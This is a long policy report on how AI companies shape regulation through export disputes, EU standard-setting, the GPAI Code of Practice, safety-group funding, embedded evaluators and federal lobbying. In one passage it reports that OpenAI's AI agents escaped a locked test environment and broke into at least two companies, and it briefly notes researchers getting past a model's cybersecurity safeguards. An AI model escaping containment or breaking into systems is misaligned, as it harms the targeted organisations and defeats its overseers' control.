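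Contracts give officials a cruder form of leverage. The Trump administration planned to phase out government use of Anthropic's products over six months in a dispute over the company's limits on autonomous weapons, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge called the Pentagon's supply-chain designation "Orwellian". In May 2026 Anthropic was still sharing unreleased models with CAISI under a renegotiated agreement. The government could hurt the company financially but had not, by then, made it change its policy.

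The strongest example is the government's power to take a product off the market. Anthropic launched the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models on 9 June 2026. Three days later the government imposed emergency export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology, and ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026), Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it suspended both models worldwide. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after Anthropic worked with the Commerce Department and CAISI on a new filter. Mythos 5 remained open only to a limited number of vetted American organisations.

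In this case the company wanted to go ahead, officials objected, and the officials won. This is hard to describe as companies deciding for themselves, but the officials' power came from export law, not from a testing agreement. Mutual dependence also does little to open a subsystem to outsiders. If companies need permission and officials need models, both have a reason to settle matters privately, and people who can offer neither are left out.

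Officials still relied on the industry for much of what they knew. The warning about Fable 5 came from researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past some of its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic replied, based on its own internal tests, that rival models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws. The claim that the new filter blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases also comes from Anthropic.

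## Company experts in technical standard-setting

Company knowledge also reaches the law through technical standards, which explain how to do what a law requires only in general terms. Few people outside an industry read them. Cairney's point that closed groups present their subject as dull or technical fits standards committees especially well, and some of their standards now carry legal weight for AI.

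### How a standard acquires legal force

Since 1985 the European Union has limited many of its product laws to "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to recognised standards organisations. Two of them, CEN and CENELEC, work together on AI. They are private associations of national bodies such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR.

When an EU law obliges companies to manage the risks of a product, the European Commission can ask CEN and CENELEC for a standard describing how to do it. A committee of experts writes a draft, and the national standards bodies collect public comments and then vote. The Commission checks the finished text against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow the standard then have a "presumption of conformity", which means that regulators treat them as complying with the parts of the law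 it covers. A company may use another method, but it then has to show that the method meets the law, so most will prefer the standard.

The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that such standards form part of EU law, and in 2024 it found an overriding public interest in disclosing them. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission argued that the ruling applies only once a standard has been cited in the Official Journal. On that view, people may read the finished standard but have no right to the drafts and minutes showing how the committee arrived at it.

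The United States has no equivalent system for AI. NIST, the federal standards agency, publishes voluntary guidance, which has legal force only if a law or contract refers to it.

### Article 17 and its standard

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement. Article 17 requires providers of these systems to run a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring their products. The Commission asked for standards on this and other duties in May 2023, before the Act was final. Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC had set up in 2021, took on the work.

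SC 42, the AI committee of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, had already written a management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, with a Microsoft employee as editor. Large American technology companies pushed JTC 21 to use it, according to *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels. Companies that sell worldwide would rather follow one set of procedures than two.

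In ISO/IEC 42001, risk means risk to the organisation, while the AI Act covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. An expert who sat on both committees told the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that the international definition would have let firms balance profit against human rights. The Commission judged the standard unsuitable for Article 17. The group said the dispute delayed the start of work by more than a year. According to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a separate European project was approved in October 2024, seventeen months after the Commission's request.

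By spring 2025 the whole set of AI standards was late. Euronews (2025) reported that CEN and CENELEC, which had planned to finish by August 2025, now expected to finish in 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls the measures they adopted that October an exceptional package. According to the law firm CMS, the measures included fewer stages before publication and a smaller drafting group for the most delayed texts, and several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus.

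The Article 17 draft then failed its first vote. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), produced for JTC 21, reports that too few national bodies supported it, whether counted equally or by population. National bodies and others had sent in 1,288 comments, and the committee spent five days in London in March 2026 on the disputed ones. CEN and CENELEC adopted the revised standard, EN 18286, on 12 July, and it became usable for legal compliance on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It was the first AI Act standard to reach that stage, 41 months after the Commission's request.

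The EU AI Act's high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the regulation's stated reasons include late standards and slow preparation by national authorities.

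Companies therefore gained at least sixteen months without these duties, and some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected the largest companies of stalling on purpose. That is possible, but nobody has published evidence of it. The Commission's Joint Research Centre observed in 2024 that agreement on the scope of new projects was hard to reach, and Smith blames the delay on the complexity of the subject and the standards bodies' limited resources. Some companies also complained about the process. *Making digital regulation work* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), whose lead author is on the board of the German AI Association, lists unequal influence in the committees among the problems for AI providers and warns of the burden on start-ups.

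### Who sits on the committees

Nobody outside JTC 21 has a full membership list. Its code of conduct forbids participants to reveal who else attends, and its online document platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. Its size is also uncertain, with figures ranging from 195 to "300-plus", the number in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee and found 143. It also counted members of the national committees that decide how each country votes, where those committees publish their membership.

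| Committee | Basis of the count | Industry | Universities, research and think tanks | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 (European) | 143 people found online | 55% with consultants, 38% without | 16% | 9% |
| French national committee | Published list | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| British national committee | Published list of 89 | More than half | About 20% | 2% |
| Dutch national committee | Published list of 52 | 58% | Not given | Not given |

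JTC 21's own survey in spring 2025 had a different result. Of 195 eligible participants, 146 replied, and the Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half. Much of the difference may come from how consultants are classified. If the 24 consultants in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample would describe themselves as independents, most of that sample was from outside industry. Consultants don't have to declare publicly whom they represent, so it isn't possible to tell from either count whether they should be grouped with industry.

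Corporate Europe Observatory found four current employees each from Microsoft, IBM and Huawei on JTC 21, two from Amazon and at least one from Google. It mentions nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or xAI. More than half of the corporate members worked for European firms, many of them makers of medical devices or telecoms equipment. This mix makes sense because the committee's standards are for high-risk uses of AI, not for the general-purpose models underneath them. JTC 21 is therefore good evidence of how companies behave in standards work, but weaker evidence about frontier developers.

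The membership of SC 42, the international committee, is even harder to count. Corporate Europe Observatory found that a vice-president of Huawei's research arm chaired it and that employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA led working groups. People who had sat on both committees told the group that SC 42 consisted almost entirely of big technology firms. The only attendance figures it could find for ISO committees came from a 2004 study of ISO standards in general, in which industry and consultants made up half of the participants and non-governmental organisations 3 per cent. More than a third of JTC 21's projects closely resembled ISO/IEC texts, so the people who write those texts have an advantage in shaping European standards.

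### Why smaller groups are missing

Experts normally join JTC 21 through a national standards body, which charges a membership fee. A small German firm can join DIN, but a multinational can join the national body in every country where it has a branch, so its employees may appear in several delegations. One expert described a meeting where people from seven countries made the same point, and later learned that they had the same line manager. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, though heads of delegation must present the position their national committee has agreed.

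The work also takes time that few organisations can spare. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC said that attending meetings and collecting trade unions' comments was a full-time job. Experts usually pay for their own travel. One expert from a non-profit waited nine months for access to the documents. An officer of one national committee said that at most five of the roughly twenty people who followed its AI work wrote anything.

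EU law gives four organisations, representing small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers, a right to take part in standard-setting but no vote. The Commission gives them about €4.2 million a year in total for standards work on all subjects. National governments often do less. The European Commission's *NSBs peer-review (including SMEs and civil society inclusiveness)* (2024) found that eight of the fourteen member states that answered had no office or contact person to help small firms, campaigners or academics take part. The four organisations also have no automatic place at SC 42, so they can miss the stage when much of the wording takes shape.

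Anyone in a member country may comment on a draft during the public enquiry, but reading the draft can cost money. DIN sells the German edition of the draft for Article 17 from €149.80 (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026). It published that edition on 20 February 2026, after the European enquiry had closed.

These groups still have some influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, led the working group responsible for EN 18286, and the consumer organisation ANEC reports that its experts contributed to the standard from the beginning. Corporate Europe Observatory's complaint also led to an official inquiry. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman called for more openness about how these standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Ombudsman can recommend changes but not order them.

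### The case for letting practitioners write standards

The Commission defends industry's role on practical grounds. Writing a testable requirement takes people who have built and tested such systems, and companies are the main users of the standards. It argues that applying the conflict-of-interest rules it uses for its own expert groups would exclude every company that provides AI. This is a fair point, since a standard that engineers could not follow would not protect anyone.

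The other defence is that standards bodies work by consensus, so no single firm can impose its text. The history of EN 18286 supports this. Companies influenced the standard, which covers Article 17, but did not control it. Large companies wanted the international standard and did not get it, and the national bodies voted down the first draft. The Commission, which had seven officials observing the committee, could also refuse to cite a text it disliked. In February 2025 it reviewed every draft and found problems with many details.

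However, consensus protects only the people who are present. A trade union that can't afford to attend cannot object, while a company with staff in five delegations can object through each of them. Consensus is also slow, and here the delay postponed the duties. The two defences also weaken each other a little, because the fast track that CEN and CENELEC adopted to save the timetable partly relied on cutting back the stages at which people could disagree.

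Another objection is that some decisions, such as how much bias to accept in a hiring system, are not engineering decisions. Sebastian Hallensleben, the chair of JTC 21, conceded that standards tend to prescribe a process rather than an outcome, which makes outcomes harder to enforce. A company could follow every step of a standard and still sell a discriminatory product.

### From company safety policies to official documents

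American standard-setting for frontier AI has been looser. In February 2024 NIST launched a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities, civil society groups and public bodies to support the new US AI Safety Institute. Unlike JTC 21, NIST published the members' names, but the list does not show who did the work. The government also controlled the agenda. In March 2025 it reportedly sent members a revised agreement that dropped references to AI safety and fairness and asked them to work on reducing "ideological bias".

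The four founders of the Frontier Model Forum limited membership to companies that develop frontier models. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum publishes papers on how to test models for dangerous abilities and how to write a safety policy, and it helps run a research fund of more than $10 million. In 2025 its members agreed to share information with each other about threats and weaknesses in their models. The Forum has no official authority, and campaigners, unions and academics are not members. But governments looking for an agreed industry method can get one from the Forum, written by the companies that would have to follow it.

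Company safety policies have had the clearest effect on official documents. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. All three name dangerous abilities in advance, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and describe the tests for them and the safeguards that would follow. The idea came partly from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish such policies. The EU then included them in its rules for general-purpose AI, and some American state laws have since done something similar.

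This influence is unusually lasting because a government that adopts the companies' policy format also adopts its assumptions. Each company writes its own policy, sets its own limits and chooses which dangers to look for. Once the format is in law, though, a company that ignores its policy may have to answer to a regulator, which was not true in 2023.

### The EU Code of Practice

Until a harmonised standard exists, providers of general-purpose models can use a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Commission's AI Office organised the drafting from September 2024 and appointed independent chairs and vice-chairs, most of them academics, to write the text. They included Yoshua Bengio, who had testified at Blumenthal's hearings, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals registered an interest, and the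 Commission received 430 written submissions.

Model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs, which other participants could not attend. Corporate Europe Observatory concluded in January 2025 that the providers would do most of the work. The separate sessions made some sense because only the providers could say whether a proposed test was feasible, but nobody else was there to challenge what they said.

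The chairs published drafts in November and December 2024 and March 2025, and the final Code on 10 July 2025, more than two months late. The most disputed change concerned discrimination. The first two drafts included large-scale discrimination among the risks that providers of the most capable models had to assess. The third moved it to a list of risks that providers only had to consider. The final version lists four risks that every such provider must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It mentions fundamental rights as one area in which to look for other risks.

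Campaign groups blamed the change on the providers' privileged access. But it also follows from the Act, which defines "systemic risk" in terms of a model's most advanced capabilities, and a model needn't be advanced to discriminate. The change is therefore poor evidence of who decided, even though it matches what the companies wanted.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral were among about two dozen companies that signed the Code in the first weeks. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Meta's refusal and xAI's partial signature make it unlikely that the companies wrote the Code for themselves. It's more likely that the chairs wrote something most of the companies could accept, and that the companies'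 existing policies had made the safety chapter easy to agree to.

Much depends on how officials interpret the Code. Its eighth safety commitment, for example, requires a provider to assign responsibility for overseeing risk, for owning it, for support and monitoring, and for assurance. More than a year after the Code was published, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) still had to clarify what this meant and what to do first. The four roles resemble the four layers of the White House Accord that Mark Zuckerberg drafted, but other safety-critical industries divide responsibility in much the same way, so neither text necessarily copied the other.

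Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models that break the AI Act. Meta can be fined just like the companies that signed the code of practice, but it has to find its own way of showing that it complies.

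## AI safety organisations as insiders

METR, whose ideas helped shape the company safety policies that governments later copied, belongs to a wider group of donors, think tanks, researchers and campaigners who fear that advanced AI could kill people on a vast scale or escape human control. Some of them demonstrate outside company offices, but others pay for congressional staff, have sat on a company's board or work from a company's offices. Opponents of nuclear power, by contrast, had to go to court before regulators took their questions seriously.

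### Grants, fellows and a licensing plan

The best-known donor is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It is close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the uses of money and time that do the most good. Many of the movement's members worry about human extinction. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published by Politico in October 2023, traced the donor's grants and personal connections.

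| Recipient | Amount | Year | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $30 million | 2017 | AI developer; the grant was for safety work |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | $55 million, then $42 million | 2019 and 2021 | Georgetown University think tank |
| Horizon Institute for Public Service | Nearly $3 million | 2022 | Pays specialists to work in government |
| Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million | 2022 | Organised a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI |
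| RAND Corporation | $5.5 million, then $10 million | 2023 | Think tank; the grants were for AI risks and biosecurity |

The Horizon grant had the most direct link to lawmaking. Under a 1970 law on staff exchanges, Horizon pays fellows' salaries while they work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. By late 2023 Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who hosted the AI Insight Forums with Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Photographs show at least two fellows at the first forum. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest because fellows might draft laws that affected companies with ties to their funder.

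Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the programme pursues no particular policy goals, does not screen applicants for their views on long-term risk and does not direct fellows to particular offices. An Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 differed slightly from this account, inviting candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks" but also saying that the programme valued ideological diversity. Heinrich's office said the senator made his own decisions, and Young's said its fellow had little to do with AI. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether his fellow was helping with his plan to license AI companies. The investigation provides strong evidence of access but weaker evidence of influence, because it did not identify any clause in a bill that a fellow had written or changed.

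In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, wrote a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He asked other recipients not to post it online, and RAND said this was because it was unfinished. Five months later Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licences for AI companies. Alstott's proposal may have helped, but Sam Altman of OpenAI had also urged Congress to adopt licensing, so we can't tell where the senators got the idea.

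Politico's follow-up, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, quoted a critic who called the money for AI policy fellows "overwhelmingly lopsided". Zwetsloot argued that government lacks its own experts and needs them partly to avoid being overpowered by corporate lobbyists. After the Office of Technology Assessment closed, Congress was likely to accept free specialists from anyone who offered them.

The donor also had close ties to two of the companies. Moskovitz took part in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, and in 2023 an Open Philanthropy official, Luke Muehlhauser, sat on Anthropic's four-member board. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and once shared a home with her brother Dario, its chief executive. Jason Matheny, who ran RAND, joined the trust that oversees Anthropic's public mission. Sam Altman of OpenAI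 had led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company in 2016.

Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic and that it was misguided to think money motivated the donors or their grantees. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from his Anthropic shares into philanthropy. These answers address personal enrichment, but a group can be closed without it. People who have lived, worked and invested together may trust each other's account of the problem more than a stranger's, and this is usually how such groups decide which questions are serious.

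### Evaluators with company laptops

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR researchers work laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk staff, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. METR will publish its own assessments. Anthropic may ask it to remove customer data, legal advice and details of how the models are built, but may not ask it to withhold an assessment. METR may then tell readers that material was removed and whether it agrees. Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

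Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the inspectors whom regulators station inside the largest banks. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025), written before that arrangement began, compares company-backed evaluators to credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the banks whose bonds they rated and so had a reason to be generous. METR falls somewhere between the two. It can publish its findings, which most government testers now do not, but it has no regulator behind it and depends on Anthropic for continued access.

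An earlier METR project gives some idea of how independent such a group can be. On 5 November METR reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before. The finding was awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive had called for slower progress less than two months earlier and which was preparing to sell shares to the public. But Anthropic had redacted much of the report. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

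### Do safety groups help companies avoid rules, or write them?

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley who attended the first Insight Forum, worried in 2023 that talk of human extinction would draw lawmakers' attention away from bias, misinformation and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, added that Congress pays attention to technology so briefly that it may have only one chance to pass a law. RAND's spokesman answered that analysts can discuss catastrophic risks and present harms at the same time.

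Yew and Judge offer a more precise account of how safety language could weaken regulation. They draw on the legal scholar Tim Wu, who wrote in 2003 that people can reduce the burden of a law by getting around it or by changing it. Changing a law usually means lobbying, but Yew and Judge argue that technical tools can have the same effect. In their account, companies first present tests of dangerous abilities as rigorous enough to show when a model needs stronger safeguards, which makes their voluntary policies look sufficient. The companies then call the science of testing too new to write into binding law and ask governments to help develop it. The resulting research makes the tests more credible, which further supports the voluntary policies. Yew and Judge call this regulatory backburning, after the practice of fighting a wildfire with a smaller, controlled one.

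Yew and Judge quote companies doing both things. OpenAI described risk evaluation as "nascent" in a 2023 submission to the US government, and Dario Amodei gave the same reason in 2024 for not legislating "too prescriptively, too early". Holding both views can be reasonable, since a rough test may be good enough to make a company cautious but still too rough to justify a fine. Yew and Judge don't claim that the tests are useless, and they criticise the companies, not the advocacy groups. Company statements also can't show whether any legislator was persuaded.

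The argument about nascent science has also changed. In June 2026, Anthropic and Amodei published a legislative proposal on testing frontier models in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Amodei (2026) went further that November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asking for laws that require risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI systems that build their own successors. Any such law would end the purely voluntary system that Yew and Judge describe, though a company that helps write it can still keep it weak.

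The claim that catastrophic risk crowds out other concerns has mixed support. *AI Safety* (2024), a paper on the European AI Act, notes that "safety" in the 2021 draft mostly meant people's health and rights, while by December 2023 the wording was more about the AI itself. But ChatGPT appeared between the two texts, which gave the drafters another reason to write about general-purpose models. The final Act also kept its strict duties for uses such as hiring, though they now start later than the rules for general-purpose models. Congress, by contrast, addressed a present harm in the Take It Down Act, while testing before release is still voluntary.

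Industry figures, including David Sacks, make nearly the opposite charge, that fear of catastrophe leads to rules that protect the leading companies. Raji agreed with them about licensing, which she thought would entrench the few firms able to comply. Levine replied that rules for frontier models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic but not smaller firms, which build less dangerous systems. His answer doesn't cover small firms that want to build frontier models themselves. The rules would apply to them just as they became serious rivals.

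If such rules mainly protected the leading companies, we would expect those companies to want them. Altman asked for licences in 2023, but Jack Clark of Anthropic opposed them because licensing "looks like picking winners". The AI Now Institute describes how large parts of the industry fought California's SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on the largest developers, even though the bill covered only a narrow class of models. *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, published in Transformer, an AI newsletter sympathetic to safety groups, counted thirty Meta lobbyists and argued that the real opponents of both the ethics and safety camps were companies like Meta.

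The safety groups wanted compulsory rules, including licences, but got testing institutes that depend on the companies' consent and some narrower state laws. This looks more like companies adopting the parts of the safety programme they were willing to accept than like safety groups directing policy or working for the companies.

### The warnings become public

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

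A week later employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, all at companies that build frontier models. By the next day there were more than 1,200 (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (text reproduced by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They argue that each company and country is under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone.

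The Decoder points out that the statement, a petition from a thousand employees, does not ask for a pause and that its signatories disagree. It was also less of a revolt than it might seem, because Amodei signed it, OpenAI endorsed it as a company, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

Other campaigns stood much further from the companies. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. The Center for AI Safety reports that more than 50,000 people signed the call, including Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians from left and right. Protest groups such as PauseAI want governments to stop the most advanced work altogether. People have also left the companies to speak more freely. One was the Anthropic researcher Jacob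 Coxon, who resigned in September 2026, warning that AI could kill everyone.

That month, state politicians also put pressure on the companies. The lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI wrote, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), that coordination among the companies to slow development was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. These legislators had already passed their own rules, so their request that the companies act together suggests that they thought state power was limited.

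Eight days later, Amodei (2026) framed the debate with the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It proposed that companies first let outside evaluators work inside them, that companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and that democratic governments finally seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to letting evaluators in. Amodei wrote that a pause had "made little sense" in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones, but argued that even a year or two of extra time could now be used well.

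Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis backed him. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump refused to slow down and that China's state-run *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold China back. Some readers saw the plan as a marketing ploy before Anthropic's share sale. That motive is possible, but it doesn't explain why rivals agreed or why Anthropic let METR publish unwelcome findings.

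A more serious problem is that pacing could make the group more closed. A few rivals would have to agree on how fast to work, which Amodei admitted was "legally challenging" without government help. He also wanted companies to set voluntary standards while legislation was pending, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Smaller firms and outside critics would have little part in this unless governments gave them one.

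### Quiet influence or public pressure

In his November essay, Amodei argues for working from inside the industry because the danger of AI depends heavily on how its builders behave, and a careful company can improve how the others behave. When Anthropic hires someone who chose it for a particular safety practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies soon take more interest in the practice. He calls this a race to the top. He concedes that a company influences others most when it leads, and that leading speeds up the field.

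thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the strategy is a bad bargain if the best practice in the industry is still far too weak, since it encourages everyone to race towards superintelligence as well. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's American organisation, has argued that funders close to effective altruism won't pay for public campaigns for a pause because they fear losing influence. People who believe that a pause is necessary can't get it from an insider who rejects one, and Amodei calls pausing both infeasible and undesirable.

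A related argument began in October 2025 over whether safety advocates should make a deal with the industry. Dean Ball, who later joined OpenAI, and the policy writer Anton Leicht proposed a federal law on frontier AI in exchange for overriding many state AI laws. They thought the advocates' position could only get worse, because child safety and jobs would crowd out catastrophic risk as more voters came to care about AI, and the industry's new political money would frighten legislators. In their view, an early deal might be the advocates' last chance to get anything, even if it meant abandoning allies who cared about other harms.

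Shakeel Hashim answered Leicht and Ball in Transformer's *A deal not worth making*. He thought the threat from political money was overstated, and that the deal could not pass the Senate because Democrats would demand exceptions that cost Republican votes. He also argued that abandoning allies would confirm the suspicion that safety groups were "in bed with industry" and leave them without help in the next fight. He preferred a deal that exchanged federal frontier safety rules for an override of state laws on that subject alone. Public campaigning offers safety groups the wider set of allies that Leicht and Ball wanted to give up, though those allies may want different laws.

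Safety supporters have since put money into elections, including through the group Public First. When Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, two sponsors of state safety bills, announced campaigns for the House, many supporters said they were giving each the $7,000 maximum, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*.

The following year someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress, a version of the same deal that would replace a good deal of state law with federal rules. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that campaigns for state AI laws, objected that the bill seemed to make it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. He also cited Anthropic's enormous spending on computing power and its decision to drop its promise to slow down alone if it could not show that its models were safe. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports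 that Amodei replied by pointing to the company's support for California's safety law, its delay in releasing Mythos and its costly quarrel with the Pentagon. In his November essay Amodei opposed any broad override of state laws.

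## Lobbying and election spending, 2023–2026

The lobbying operation that produced Anthropic's draft bill for Congress did not exist when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In mid-2022, Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia had no federal lobbyists. By 2026, each was spending more than $1 million a quarter on them, and people at OpenAI and Anthropic were also funding opposite sides of congressional campaigns.

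### What lobbying reports contain

Companies that lobby the federal government must file a report every quarter under a 1995 law. The report gives their total lobbying spending, rounded to the nearest $10,000, names the lobbyists, lists the agencies and houses of Congress they contacted, and briefly describes the subjects. It doesn't name the officials they met or divide the spending by subject. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that a bill's presence in a report doesn't show whether the company supported it, and that the spending doesn't show that any decision changed.

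The law also exempts people who spend less than a fifth of their time for a client on lobbying. A chief executive who sometimes dines with senators or talks to the president need not register, so the reports miss some of the most valuable contact. They also omit contact in places the law doesn't cover, such as the federal energy regulator's proceedings. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a study for the consumer group Public Citizen, describes data-centre companies taking part in these.

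Companies can also choose between two definitions of lobbying. Nvidia uses the one in the tax code, while OpenAI and Anthropic use the one in the lobbying law, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby* (2026). The tax definition includes some state lobbying and appeals to the public, so comparisons between Nvidia and the other two are approximate.

### Spending by company

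The table gives federal lobbying totals in millions of dollars.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 19.2 | 24.4 | 26.3 | 19.0 to September |
| Google (through its parent, Alphabet) | 14.5 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 9.4 to June |
| Microsoft | 10.6 | 10.4 | 10.1 | 5.6 to June |
| Nvidia | about 0.6 | 0.6 | 5.0 | 4.7 to September |
| OpenAI | 0.3 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 3.7 to September |
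| Anthropic | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 in January–March, 1.0 in July–September | 5.7 to September |

Most of the figures come from Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. *Big Tech Cozies Up to New Administration* (Minkin 2025) gives 2024 totals and the change from 2023, which together give the 2023 figures for the three largest firms. The 2025 column uses Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, which has no Anthropic total. Figures for the first half of 2026 come from Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) and *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Figures for July to September come from Infobae and, for Meta, from *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold 2026). Anthropic's figures for its first two years come from TechCrunch's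 *AI companies upped their federal lobbying spend in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025).

Other counts of the same filings give different totals. Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025), the source for OpenAI's 2023 figure, puts Google's spending in 2024 at $12.1 million. Issue One's figure for Alphabet is $14.8 million, probably because Alphabet's other businesses lobby too. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million together for the third quarter of 2026, but the companies' own reports add up to $5.8 million. POGO may have added reports by outside lobbying firms, whose fees the companies' totals already include. All the counts show that spending by these three companies rose steeply. Anthropic's, for example, rose from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.1 million in the third quarter of 2026.

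The totals for Meta, Google and Microsoft, including Meta's $26 million, cover many subjects besides AI. Meta was fighting over children's safety online for most of this period, and Issue One says it tried to get immunity from lawsuits on that subject written into the Kids Online Safety Act. Google lobbied on at least a dozen AI and children's safety bills in late 2025, according to Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026). Bloomberg Government estimates that lobbyists earned almost $130 million for AI-related work in a single year, apparently 2025. Any such estimate needs a rule for deciding how much money to count as AI lobbying, because the filings don't divide spending by subject.

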